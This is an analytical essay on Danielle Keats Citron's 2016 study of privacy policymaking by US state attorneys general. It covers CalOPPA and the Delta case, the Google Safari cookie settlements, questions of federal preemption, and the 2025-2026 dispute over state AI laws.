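# Danielle Keats Citron's "The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General" (2016)

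## The study and the offices it examined

Danielle Keats Citron, an American law professor who studies privacy, published *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* in the *Notre Dame Law Review* in 2016, while she taught at the University of Maryland. A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state, who advises state agencies, represents the state in court, and can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. Citron argued that these officials had made much of American privacy policy but had received little attention from scholars.

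They could do so because the United States had little general privacy law. Congress had passed statutes for particular fields, such as health care, credit reporting and websites for children under thirteen. Ordinary consumer protection law governed most other uses of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version, and AGs enforce their states' versions.

### Elected lawyers with a broad statute

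Voters elect the AG in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which AGs use to share expertise and coordinate joint work. Governors appoint the AG in five states, the legislature chooses the AG in Maine, and the supreme court appoints the AG in Tennessee.

Those elections began as a way to weaken governors by dividing executive power among several officials. Marshall (2006) traced the history in *Break Up the Presidency*. Of the thirteen original states, only Rhode Island elected its AG, but during the nineteenth century most new states wrote an elected AG into their constitutions, and many older states amended theirs to match. Minnesota's drafters, mindful of the colonists' dislike of royal governors, split executive power among six elected officers. AGs embraced consumer protection much later, in the late 1960s and 1970s, and turned to privacy in the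 1990s, starting with telemarketing, spam, spyware and websites that had no privacy policy.

In Citron's account, AGs tend to set their priorities according to residents' complaints because they need votes and often want higher office. In Indiana, for instance, unwanted phone calls are the most common complaint, and the AG's office has made illegal telemarketing a priority. An AG can also act without winning over colleagues. Kathleen McGee, who ran the New York office's internet bureau, told Citron that it did not have "the politics of five commissioners" to deal with.

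AGs bring privacy cases mainly under their state's law against unfair or deceptive acts and practices, or UDAP law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) encouraged states to pass these laws, partly because it needed help and AGs had no power to enforce the FTC Act. Much like section 5 of that act, a typical UDAP law bans deceptive commercial practices and unfair ones, meaning practices whose harms outweigh their benefits.

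A company can face an unfairness claim even if it has promised its customers nothing. For example, the online advertising firm DoubleClick used cookies, small files stored in a browser, to track people across the web. The FTC dropped its inquiry in January 2001 because the firm had broken no promise. Ten AGs sued anyway, on the theory that tracking people without clear notice was unfair in itself. In 2002 DoubleClick agreed to adopt a privacy policy, let people opt out of its cookies, and undergo annual privacy audits for three years.

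State laws also differ from section 5 and from one another. Some, including those of Connecticut and Massachusetts, ban unfair practices without requiring proof of harm to consumers, while others ban only deception. UDAP laws let AGs seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation in California and up to $50,000 in Illinois. The FTC could not seek civil penalties under section 5 for unfair or deceptive data security practices.

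### From a proposed bill to a lawsuit

AGs exert much of their influence before any lawsuit. In many states the AG can propose legislation, and in 2015 Delaware adopted four privacy and data security laws that its AG, Matt Denn, had proposed. AGs also bring companies, advocacy groups and experts together, hoping they will agree on good practice. Their offices publish guidance explaining how they interpret the law, with examples of conduct they would treat as unfair or deceptive. Some also help individual companies. Vermont's office, with a local university, offered businesses free tests of their computer security.

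State attorneys general also use publicity and warning letters. A company worried about its reputation may change its practices before anyone sues, and a warning letter often resolves the matter.

If it does not, the office can open a formal investigation and issue a civil investigative demand (CID), an order that requires documents or testimony before a lawsuit begins. The office may need little justification. In 1976, a Kentucky court adopted the US Supreme Court's view that law enforcers may check on a company even out of "official curiosity". An office can also send a CID to someone it does not suspect of wrongdoing, if it has a reasonable basis to think the person has relevant information.

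Most state privacy investigations end in an informal agreement, usually an assurance of voluntary compliance (AVC). An AVC closes the investigation, usually without a court ruling on whether the company broke the law. The company agrees to start or stop certain practices, and typically pays a fine and the state's legal fees. In some states, the attorney general must offer a company an AVC before suing. Citron thinks offices rely on AVCs too heavily, because the typical AVC carries no automatic penalty if the company violates it.

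When a practice affects consumers across the country, AGs often run a multistate action, an investigation or settlement that several of them pursue together. One office, or a small executive committee of offices, leads. The states issue similar demands, share what they find and negotiate jointly, but any lawsuits remain separate. NAAG's Privacy Working Group coordinates this work, and its members hold monthly calls. The arrangement lets a small office take part in a case it could not staff alone.

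### The argument

Earlier writing on American privacy law had focused on legislation, federal agencies (especially the FTC), and the privacy officers companies employ to regulate themselves. Citron presented her article as the first in-depth study of what state attorneys general contribute. Her central idea is the privacy norm, a standard of conduct that companies come to treat as expected, whether or not it is written in a statute.

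Citron credits state attorneys general with creating norms in seven areas: privacy policies, data breach notification, respect for consumers' choices about tracking, limits on the use of lawfully collected data, sexual privacy, teenagers' privacy, and telephone privacy. She sees them reinforcing federal norms in four more: enforcement of federal privacy statutes, data security, the sale of customer data in bankruptcies, and the appointment of people within companies to oversee privacy.

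The line between the two groups is unclear. When the retailer RadioShack went bankrupt in 2015, the FTC would have accepted a sale of customer data to a buyer who agreed to be bound by the company's privacy policy. Thirty-eight AGs insisted on stricter terms, which seems to go beyond "reinforcement." RadioShack agreed to destroy most of the data and to cut the number of data points for sale on each customer from 170 to 7.

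One state's position can become national policy in several ways. A company that operates everywhere may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's standard than to run a different system for each state, an effect that the political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect". Other AGs may copy an approach that worked, and Congress may also respond. Peter Swire, President Clinton's chief privacy officer, told Citron that AGs were the reason Congress put financial privacy provisions into the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The AGs had been suing banks that shared customers' data without telling them.

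Citron finished the article just after the November 2016 election, and she expected federal privacy enforcement to slow and the states' role to grow. Donald Trump was about to take office with a Republican Congress. Two of the FTC's five seats were empty and its chair was leaving, and the Federal Communications Commission had three openings. Republican lawmakers had promised to reshape the federal consumer finance regulator. Citron had a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress twice shut down the FTC because lawmakers thought it had pursued used car dealers, funeral homes and children's advertising too aggressively. Reagan-era leadership then nearly halted the agency's work, and AGs and class action lawyers stepped in.

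Later developments fit the forecast at least loosely. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), twenty states have comprehensive consumer privacy laws in effect, and AGs still rely on UDAP laws as well. By October 2025, the advocacy group EPIC had published a survey of AG privacy enforcement from 2020 to 2024 (Dissent, 2025, *State Attorneys General & Privacy*). We can't tell from either fact whether a federal retreat was the cause.

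### The records and the interviews

Citron went to primary sources because so little literature existed. She used each state's open records law to ask attorney general offices around the country for material from 2010 onward on consumers' personal data. She defined the subject broadly, including data breaches, spyware, robocalls, and facial recognition. She requested pre-investigatory letters to companies, assurances of voluntary compliance, litigation documents, multistate settlements, guidance, and papers on legislation that the office had proposed or supported.

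Forty-two states and one territory supplied material to Citron. Alabama, Arkansas, Tennessee and Virginia refused because she was not a resident. New Jersey and South Dakota never answered. Montana asked for $263.79 and Nebraska for $4,255.76. She thought these fees exorbitant because neither office seemed to have much to disclose.

She also held semi-structured interviews, which follow a set of questions but leave room to depart from them. She spoke to three serving AGs (Kamala Harris of California, George Jepsen of Connecticut and Greg Zoeller of Indiana), to Douglas Gansler, a former AG of Maryland, and to current or former staff from thirteen states. She asked how privacy problems reached the office, whether UDAP laws were adequate, what informal agreements offered compared with litigation, and how far the office looked to the FTC for guidance. Staff talked mostly about day-to-day investigations,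 and the AGs about priorities.

Citron names fourteen states as leaders in privacy enforcement. Eight are in the East (Vermont, Massachusetts, Connecticut, New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Maryland and North Carolina), three are in the Midwest (Ohio, Indiana and Illinois), and the others are Texas, California and Washington. She counts another twenty-seven that had joined at least one multistate investigation in the previous five years. Georgia, New Hampshire and Utah reported no privacy enforcement in that time.

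The twenty-seven "states" include the District of Columbia, and the counts look too low. Citron's own list of participants in a 2013 settlement with Google, over data that its Street View cars collected from wireless networks, includes Delaware, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico, Rhode Island and South Carolina, but none of the six appears in either of her groups. Kentucky sat on the executive committee. If this is an error, it weakens her case by understating how many states participated.

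### How far the evidence goes

The records are the more reliable half of the evidence. They show what offices did and on what terms, and they allow some counting. Texas, for example, produced eleven AVCs, seven settlement agreements and three judgments from the previous five years, while California produced five lawsuits and no AVCs. But the files probably overrepresent successful investigations, because one that an office quietly dropped would leave little record except perhaps an early letter. The FTC sometimes publishes closing letters on privacy cases, but AGs do not.

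The interviews explain why officials chose one tool over another, which no settlement document would reveal. But they are officials' accounts of their own work, and the argument relies heavily on them in places. For example, Citron answers the complaint that companies could face fifty separate investigations over the same conduct by saying that this rarely happens. She relies mainly on Sara Cable, an assistant AG in Massachusetts, who called the idea "an illusion". Cable was well placed to know but hardly neutral. Citron also drew on press coverage and the views of privacy lawyers in private practice, but nine of the thirteen states whose staff she interviewed were on her list of leaders, and she interviewed nobody from the three offices that reported no activity.

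An earlier draft was titled *Privacy Enforcement Pioneers*. Its abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Citron Article on State AGs and Privacy Law Development*, mentions the interviews before the records. If Citron worked in that order, what officials told her may have influenced how she read the records.

The larger difficulty is that the study cannot separate the effect of an AG's work from everything else that was pushing companies the same way, because it has no comparison group of similar companies or states that went without AG pressure. For example, Citron lists breach notification among the norms that AGs created, and AGs did back the bills. Yet in a footnote she credits California's law, the first in the country, to the hard work of a state legislator, Joe Simitian, with the AG in support. Her method cannot show whether the law would have passed without the AG.

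Citron also worked with Harris, one of her central figures. She discloses in note 174 that she had advised Harris and Harris's executive team on revenge porn, harassment and privacy since the fall of 2014. She spoke at a task force meeting that Harris convened in February 2015, and again that October at the press conference for Harris's initiative against nonconsensual sexual images, the same week she interviewed Harris. The disclosure is frank, but it appears in the discussion of sexual privacy, so someone who read only the methods passage would miss it.

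Citron was helping with the sexual privacy policy she judged, so I would count that tie heavily against her assessment of Harris's record in this area.

Harris's campaign for privacy policies in mobile apps took place mostly in 2012, before Citron began advising her, so the concern about that campaign is sympathy for a colleague rather than a stake in the work.

### Reception

Attendees at the 2016 Privacy Law Scholars Conference, where academics and practitioners discuss unfinished work, voted the paper one of two winners of an award from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), according to IAPP's *AG enforcement, algorithmic discrimination top PLSC line up*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank where Citron was a senior fellow, gave it a second award that year. The blog post *There's another sheriff in town* called the conference paper an "exploratory study",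 which describes the design better than "in-depth" does.

Other scholars have since written about the subject, including Dishman (2021), who treated multistate actions over data as a form of national policymaking in *Settling Data Protection Law*. An edited version of Citron's article, *The Privacy Policymaking of State AGs*, is in the casebook for a fall 2025 Harvard Law School course on the role of the state AG. Another casebook chapter, H2O's *Privacy, Antitrust, and State Attorneys General*, relies on the article for its account of AGs' authority over privacy, which is followed by a question for students about whether this is a proper role for an AG.

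## California's campaign for privacy policies in mobile apps

In the late 1990s, AGs from California and four other states held a series of meetings with Silicon Valley leaders, including Google's founders, but could not persuade companies to adopt privacy policies voluntarily. In 2003 California became the first state to require websites and online services to have privacy policies. William Lockyer, then the state's AG, had proposed the law, the California Online Privacy Protection Act (CalOPPA).

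A privacy policy puts a company's promises in writing, so an AG's office can treat a broken promise as deception. This makes the policy useful to the AG even though it does not limit what the company collects. Citron adds that a company has to think about its practices to describe them.

### From the app stores to court

CalOPPA, a 2003 law, predated smartphone apps. In May 2011, the Future of Privacy Forum found that nearly three-quarters of the most downloaded apps had no privacy policy. Kamala Harris, who had become California's AG that January, took the position that CalOPPA covered apps.

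Harris started with the app stores because there were too many developers to approach one by one. Six companies ran the platforms that made up most of the market: Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. In February 2012 they agreed to display each app's privacy policy where customers could read it before installing the app. Facebook joined in June, and Harris set up a privacy enforcement unit in July.

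On October 12, a message from Harris's Twitter account called United Airlines' app "fabulous", asked where its privacy policy was, and linked to CalOPPA. United had an easily accessible policy within a day, according to Travis LeBlanc, who had been one of Harris's senior advisers and so was not a fully neutral source.

On October 30, her office announced warning letters to 100 companies whose apps had no policy. The companies had thirty days to comply or risk a penalty of $2,500 for each download by a California consumer. At that rate, even a free app with 10,000 California downloads faced a theoretical penalty of $25 million. California law sets the penalty per violation, and the AG's office counted each download as a violation.

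Some companies did not respond, and the office picked Delta Air Lines as its pilot case, according to Mintz's *Delta Wins CalOPPA Case* (2016). Harris sued Delta in December 2012, in the first enforcement action under CalOPPA since the law took effect in 2004 (Inside Privacy's *Delta Succeeds in Dismissing California AG's First CalOPPA Case*). Delta had offered its Fly Delta app since October 2010. Harris alleged that the app had no conspicuous privacy policy and that the policy on Delta's website left out information about the app. Delta replied that it had posted its policies before any consumer could have been harmed, and that the app collected no personal information covered by CalOPPA (both defenses are summarized in Mondaq's *Disclose, Disclose, Disclose*).

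In January 2013, a month after suing, the office published *Privacy on the Go*, a guide for the mobile industry. It recommended posting a privacy policy and building in the standard fair information principles, such as notice, consent and security. The office also held workshops where developers told others in their field how they had handled privacy.

Citron tells these events in a different order. She puts the guide among the gentle measures that came before the coercive ones, but it came out after the lawsuit. She also says the message to United reinforced the warning letters, but the dates in her footnotes put that message eighteen days before the office announced the letters. The order matters for working out which of these steps had an effect.

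### What the 84 percent figure can show

Citron concludes that Harris's efforts "transformed" the openness of the app market. Her main evidence is that the share of free apps in Apple's store with a privacy policy rose from 40 percent in September 2011 to 84 percent in June 2012.

This big change took nine months and was complete before Harris wrote to United, sent the letters, sued Delta or published the guide, so none of those steps can have caused it.

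The February agreement is a more likely cause of the rise, though five of the nine months had passed before the platforms signed it. Citron gives no figure for February, so we can't tell how much of the rise came earlier. Some developers may have been adding policies before Harris had any agreement, since nearly three-quarters of popular apps had no policy in May 2011 and 60 percent of free Apple apps had none that September. But the two samples differ, so this is only weak evidence. The FTC was also putting pressure on the industry, reporting in February 2012 that app stores and developers almost never told parents what data they collected from children.

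In a September 2015 post on children's apps, FTC staff attributed the increase in mobile privacy policies to Harris's agreement with the platforms. Citron thought this explanation too narrow and argued that the guidance, workshops, letters and litigation had all reinforced the norm.

On the evidence Citron presents, the FTC has the better explanation. The later steps may well have had some effect, perhaps by reaching the 16 percent of free Apple apps that still had no policy, reaching apps in other stores, or keeping developers from letting their policies lapse. But Citron reports no figure after June 2012 and does not say how many of the 100 companies complied. Measuring the letters' effect would mean comparing the companies that received them with similar companies that did not, before and after October 2012.

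Citron also quotes John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, who credited Harris with taming "the Wild West in the mobile world" in January 2013, a month into the Delta case.

The evidence better supports the smaller claim that an attorney general can have real influence over national practice, even if the lawsuit added little. Harris persuaded a handful of companies to change how their app stores worked without suing anyone, and the FTC thought the change had made privacy policies more common.

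### Why Delta won

In May 2013 Judge Marla Miller dismissed the lawsuit on preemption grounds that had little to do with privacy. Preemption is the displacement of state law, or of state enforcement, by federal law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from applying laws that relate to airlines' prices, routes or services, and courts have read that ban broadly. Miller saw the suit as an attempt to use a state unfair competition law to regulate an airline's communication with consumers, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Court Dismisses Complaint Alleging Airline Privacy Violations*.

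The California Court of Appeal (2016) agreed that the 1978 act expressly preempted the suit. The court said that making Delta comply with CalOPPA would interfere with the airline's "selection and design" of its app, which it treated as a way of marketing Delta's services (Justia's *Harris v. Delta Air Lines*). It was also concerned that if each of the other 49 states imposed its own version of the law, Delta would have to design different apps for different states (quoted in Mondaq's *People ex rel. Harris v. Delta*).

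That second argument seems weak given the facts in 2016. Delta could have written one privacy policy that satisfied California and used it everywhere. Delaware had recently passed a similar law, but its AG had modeled it on California's. The worry makes more sense as a prediction, since a third state could have demanded something incompatible.

The ruling did not help companies outside the airline industry, as Mintz pointed out. A hotel chain or a game developer still had to comply with CalOPPA. But Harris's office had brought its test case against a company in an industry with unusually strong federal protection, so the case ended without a decision on how to count violations. The court's reasoning means California probably could not have forced United to post a policy, but United did so anyway. This is a good example of what Citron means by a privacy norm, and of an AG getting compliance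 with a demand that the courts might not have backed.

Citron mentions Delta's victory only in a footnote. In another footnote, she writes that preemption challenges to state UDAP laws have failed, citing a 1985 decision that the FTC Act does not preempt those laws. Her claim is right about the FTC Act but wrong in general, since Harris's suit against Delta under California's UDAP law failed because federal airline law preempted it.

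### One state's standard, everywhere

CalOPPA was well placed to spread through the California effect, in which companies follow the strictest state's standard everywhere. Vogel thought this more likely when the strict state has a large market and its standard has wide support among policy groups. Complying also cost little, since one privacy policy can serve every user, and few developers would want to leave the California market. Harris was open about wanting this wider effect, saying in June 2012 that stronger protections in her state could "benefit consumers around the world".

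The effect is weaker when a company can easily treat residents of different states differently. For example, a firm that loses customer data usually has the customers' addresses and can follow each state's rules on whom to notify and when.

The first of two serious objections to letting policy spread this way is that it burdens small firms. A new developer's app is on sale in all fifty states as soon as it appears in Apple's store, but the developer may not be able to afford lawyers to check fifty sets of rules, as large companies can. Citron answers that startups can hire outside lawyers who specialize in this work, accept the risk of being "mostly compliant", or ignore the rules, since enforcers tend to go after larger companies. This describes what small firms do, but it is a poor defense of the rules, because developers who try to obey bear all the cost and are at a disadvantage to those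 who don't.

The second objection is democratic: people in Ohio used apps that followed Harris's standard, though they did not elect her and could not vote her out. Citron acknowledges in a footnote that large states have an advantage here over small ones. In the main text, she stresses that small states can have national influence too, and quotes Connecticut's AG, George Jepsen, saying that they can "punch above their weight". That does not really answer the objection, because if Connecticut can also set rules for Ohio, people there have two regulators they did not elect.

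### Should Congress displace the states?

Congress could respond by taking away AGs' power to enforce or by replacing the state laws they enforce. Citron treats these as separate questions and takes a firmer position on the first.

Citron argues for keeping state enforcers because nobody else would do enough. Private lawsuits over privacy often fail because courts have read the traditional privacy torts narrowly and commonly dismiss data breach suits when plaintiffs cannot show a concrete injury. Federal agencies have too few staff, and the FTC had brought little more than fifty data security cases in ten years. Congress had already accepted this reasoning for health records when it gave state attorneys general (AGs) power to enforce the federal health privacy law, because the responsible federal office could not manage alone. A 2015 bill would have let AGs act on data security failures only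 after the FTC declined to. Massachusetts AG Maura Healey objected that this would add delay and cost.

Citron is more open to replacing state laws. She thinks a federal law deserves serious consideration if it protects people strongly, or if it sets a minimum that states can exceed, known as a floor. Federal health and financial privacy laws already set floors for breach notification, and most AGs wanted Congress to do the same in a general breach law. Until then, she urges AGs to make their states' laws more alike. She also accepts that if state rules became so complex that their costs far exceeded their benefits, Congress should consider a national law that replaces them.

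A federal floor would not solve the problem companies complain about, because they could face one minimum standard and up to fifty stricter ones. The FTC argued that a national breach law would simplify compliance by setting a "strong and consistent" requirement, but a floor would let state requirements differ. Whether a floor is worthwhile despite this depends on how much states improve on the minimum and how much their improvements vary.

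### The limit in the Constitution

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has inferred from this power a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws affecting interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted. A state law generally fails if it clearly discriminates against interstate commerce without a valid reason unrelated to economic protectionism. It can also fail a balancing test if its burden on that commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

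Citron argues that breach notification laws do not discriminate against outside companies, because they apply to local companies too. She also argues that companies can identify where each customer lives and follow that state's rule, and that the notices alert customers to watch for fraud. She takes seriously one counterexample, California's requirement of notice when someone steals login details. A website that holds only usernames and passwords may not know where its users live, so to comply it would have to announce the breach to everyone or collect more personal data.

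This defense is in tension with the California effect, in which state rules become national policy because companies find it too expensive to follow each state's law separately. Citron says the burden is modest because companies can follow each law separately. Both claims can be true of different laws, but her defense of breach notices does not apply to app policies.

The Supreme Court has since strengthened her position. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined breeding pigs or their offspring. Most pork eaten in California comes from other states, so most of the cost of changing barns fell outside California. The producers argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected this rule. The Court also rejected, by five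 votes to four, the claim that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits, but the five disagreed about why, and six justices in all preserved the balancing test. A company challenging a state privacy law can therefore still try to prove an excessive burden, but it can no longer expect to win just because the law changes what it does in other states.

### The same dispute over AI

The argument over state AI laws repeats much of this, with higher stakes. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

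When the idea returned that autumn, 36 AGs of both parties opposed it in a letter that the National Association of Attorneys General sent to congressional leaders on November 25, 2025. Thirty-two of them represented states, and the rest represented Washington, D.C., and three territories. The AGs pointed to state laws against AI-generated explicit images, deceptive messages to voters and the use of algorithms to set rents, and argued that a broad ban would stop states from responding quickly to new risks. Of the fourteen states that Citron had named as leaders in privacy enforcement, all but Texas signed.

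President Trump then tried to act without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). His executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order listed interference with interstate commerce as one ground for suing, but *Ross* makes that argument harder for the government. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

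Colorado backed down before any court had ruled on its 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notice. EPIC said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. This was a sharp change for the FTC, which had once encouraged states to pass UDAP laws because it needed their help. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

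Congress had meanwhile moved toward imposing federal duties on AI developers in exchange for limits on the states. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also have required audits of the largest developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

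In July the two sponsors and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. That last exception matters most to AGs, because it should preserve their UDAP laws.

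The case for a single national rule is stronger for advanced AI models than it was for app policies. A developer can easily post an extra document for California, but training a different advanced model for each state is impractical, so one state's strict training rule would in effect apply nationwide. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the worst risks from those models would cross state borders. Local knowledge, one of Citron's main reasons for valuing AGs, is less useful for judging such a model than for investigating a hospital's data breach. The bill's sponsors also argue that uniform standards would spare developers from differing state rules and give them clear duties (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

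But this argument supports a national rule with substantive protections. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state protections without replacing them with federal ones, so it would easily fail Citron's test. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing, because it would impose federal duties and displace state law only in the areas those duties cover.

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute preempting state AI laws. Democrats will take control of the House in January. Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19 Trahan proposed rewriting the bill around "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, much as Citron had suggested for privacy. It is unclear who would decide which laws qualify. For example, a state law that required faster incident reports but no audits would be stricter than the federal law in one way and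 weaker in another.

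## The states' agreement with Google over browser tracking

Apple's Safari browser blocked third-party cookies by default. These cookies come from companies other than the one whose site a person is visiting, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. Google promised in its privacy policy to honor browser settings like this one, but Citron recounts that it ran code that invisibly imitated a user switching the setting to allow tracking. Legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle compared this to a Google engineer taking hold of the user's mouse and clicking a "track me" button while the user wasn't watching. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the practice in February 2012. PointRoll, an online advertising firm, had also placed cookies in Safari browsers that were set to block them.

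### Two settlements over the same cookies

The FTC settled first, in August 2012. It accused Google of breaking the promise in its privacy policy, and Google paid $22.5 million and agreed to erase the cookies. Dishman explains that the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5 and has to wait until the company breaks a settlement. Google was already under a 2011 settlement that required outside audits of its privacy practices for twenty years.

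The FTC had invited thirty-nine AGs who were also investigating Google to join its settlement, but they declined. Steven Ruckman, who had run the Maryland AG's privacy unit, told Citron that the states were more interested in controlling what Google did next. They also cared more about the secret tampering with people's browsers than about the broken promise. According to Citron, the FTC settlement did not forbid Google from overriding the settings again.

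In November 2013, the states got Google to agree, in an assurance of voluntary compliance (AVC), not to override browsers' privacy settings unless the user opted in. Google also paid $17 million, an average of about $436,000 per attorney general's office. Six of the states obtained the same ban from PointRoll in December 2014.

The FTC collected more money, but the states got the more useful term. Google could probably have met the FTC's objection by deleting the promise from its privacy policy and continuing the tracking, but under the AVC, changing the policy would not have allowed it to continue.

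### Why unfairness reaches further than deception

A deception case requires something misleading, usually a statement by the company. Dishman points out that companies could therefore escape much of the FTC's early privacy enforcement by promising nothing or by having no privacy policy. The states argued that getting around a privacy setting is unfair in itself, regardless of the company's privacy policy. Ten AGs had used similar reasoning against DoubleClick in 2001.

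Under federal law, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. Safari users could hardly have avoided the tracking, since their browsers were already set to block it. Injury is harder to show, because the tracking probably cost most of them no money. Connecticut's law doesn't require proof of harm, and the state's AG sat on the ten-state committee that led the Google investigation.

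The FTC could also have argued unfairness. It did so against the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld that use of section 5. The FTC's case against Google was therefore narrower partly by choice and partly because of the statute's limits.

The weak point in the states' theory is its idea of choice. Matt Van Hise, an assistant attorney general in Illinois, told Citron that the states investigated PointRoll because they thought it basically unfair to override someone's decision to refuse tracking. But Apple had made that choice for everyone who left the default alone. A better argument is that Google used code to fake a decision by the user, which is objectionable even if the user had never thought about cookies.

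Both investigations ended in assurances of voluntary compliance (AVCs), so no court ruled on the states' claims. When Citron wrote, the rule rested on these agreements with two companies. She says they set a precedent but calls it an open question whether other companies would follow the rule. AGs had not proposed a law requiring companies to respect privacy settings. Harris and Illinois's AG, Lisa Madigan, had backed measures requiring companies to disclose how they respond to do-not-track settings, but a company could comply by disclosing that it ignores them.

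### How quickly the states acted

Citron argues that AGs can move quickly because each office has one boss, its staff know local problems, and offices share work. The Google case is a poor example of speed. The FTC settled less than six months after the *Journal*'s story, while the states took almost twenty-one months, and nearly thirty-four months to finish with PointRoll. Having one boss helps an office that acts alone, but a group of thirty-nine offices doesn't have a single boss to decide for all of them.

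A dispute with PayPal shows the advantage better. In June 2015 New York's AG, Eric Schneiderman, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) criticized PayPal's plan to make customers accept robocalls as a condition of service. By the end of the month PayPal had agreed to robocall only those who opted in. Still, the FCC, which has five commissioners, objected just as fast, because public criticism takes less time than a settlement.

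Local knowledge explains other cases better than this one. Massachusetts and Connecticut have many hospitals and insurers, for instance, so their attorneys general concentrate on health data. Browser tracking affected people everywhere and required technical expertise, which some offices have built up. Vermont keeps a computer science professor on retainer, and Ryan Kriger, an assistant attorney general there, helped arrange privacy training for forty-four lawyers from offices around the country. A multistate settlement with the retailer TJX paid for the training.

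Members of NAAG's Privacy Working Group take turns leading investigations, and some offices specialize. Career staff in Texas have worked on the sale of bankrupt companies' customer data since 2000, under several AGs, and often lead those cases. Connecticut and Illinois often lead on data breaches. A small office such as Maine's can help by reviewing documents.

Deborah Hagan, head of consumer protection in the Illinois attorney general's office, says that states also have more bargaining power when more of them act together. That may be why the states could reject the FTC's terms and hold out for a ban. But six of them later got the same ban from PointRoll, so the size of the group may have mattered less once Google had accepted the ban.

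Cooperation can break down if an attorney general undercuts the group by accepting a weak settlement or leaves the group to win political credit. Citron thinks good relations among career staff and tight budgets usually keep these groups together.

The states and the FTC were on friendlier terms than their split over Google suggests. Ruckman called the FTC the "mother ship" on data security, because states could not easily match its technical knowledge. When forty-one AGs settled with TJX in 2009 over a data breach, they required the same kind of security program that the FTC had required. In February 2012, the month the Safari story broke, thirty-nine AGs wrote a letter criticizing Google's plan to share people's data across its services, and FTC commissioner Julie Brill publicly welcomed it. Citron suggests that the tougher terms in the Google and PointRoll agreements could push the FTC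 toward stronger rules, but gives no example of this happening with browser settings.

### When enforcers overlap

Citron thinks duplicated enforcement is rare, partly because AGs want partners to share the costs and companies prefer to negotiate with one group. But her own cases show some overlap. Google settled twice over the Safari cookies. The three major credit bureaus settled with New York in March 2015 and then, on similar terms, with thirty-one AGs led by Ohio that May.

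Citron defends both overlaps as productive. Her defense is convincing for Google, since the states obtained a ban that the FTC had not, but less so for the credit bureaus. The bureaus did need pressure. An FTC study had found errors in the credit reports of 26 percent of consumers, and Hoofnagle told Citron that the bureaus had ignored federal credit reporting law for years while federal agencies did nothing. That justifies one strong investigation, but Citron gives no evidence that the second one won anything the first had not.

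Later figures suggest that duplication depends on the type of case. In *State Attorneys General & Privacy*, EPIC's October 2025 report, Bernstein and Frascella counted 222 privacy-related cases and settlements by AGs from 2020 to 2024. They then merged those that accused the same company of very similar misconduct, which left 162. Merging reduced the number of data breach cases only from 66 to 63, but it reduced cases about the design and features of online platforms from 53 to 18, or about three cases for each dispute.

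Citron was right about data breaches, but her forecast that separate actions would stay rare was wrong for platforms. For example, many states investigated TikTok over features that they said made its feeds addictive for minors, and then sued it. Bernstein and Frascella think the pattern strongly implies that AGs were coordinating privately. Coordination may have saved the states some work, but a company still has to answer each lawsuit.

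### Lobbying

Industry may also persuade AGs to do too little. In a *New York Times* series, Eric Lipton described lawyers and former AGs using campaign donations and personal appeals at corporate-sponsored conferences to get investigations dropped or settled on favorable terms. Citron finds this troubling and suggests stronger disclosure laws. But she cites the legal scholar Mark Totten, who argued that lobbyists might capture any one AG but are unlikely to capture all fifty.

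This argument is weaker because AGs are not fully independent of one another and cannot always do the job alone. The same companies can lobby many AGs, and donors can reach several at once through each party's national association of AGs. A company facing a multistate action also does not need to win over fifty offices. According to Dishman, a few leading AGs, often from the same states, negotiate the settlement, and some of the others contribute only a signature. Influence over one or two leaders could weaken the terms for everyone.

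The main protection is that any AG can refuse a deal and sue under state law, much as the thirty-nine refused the FTC's settlement. Totten's argument therefore gives good reason to think some enforcement will survive lobbying. Enforcement by other states does not help people in a state whose AG has been captured, unless the company changes its practices nationally.

Citron adds that attorneys general have investigated companies across the economy and that ambitious politicians gain from high-profile consumer cases. Both points are fair, but her records would probably not show an investigation that lobbyists had stopped early.

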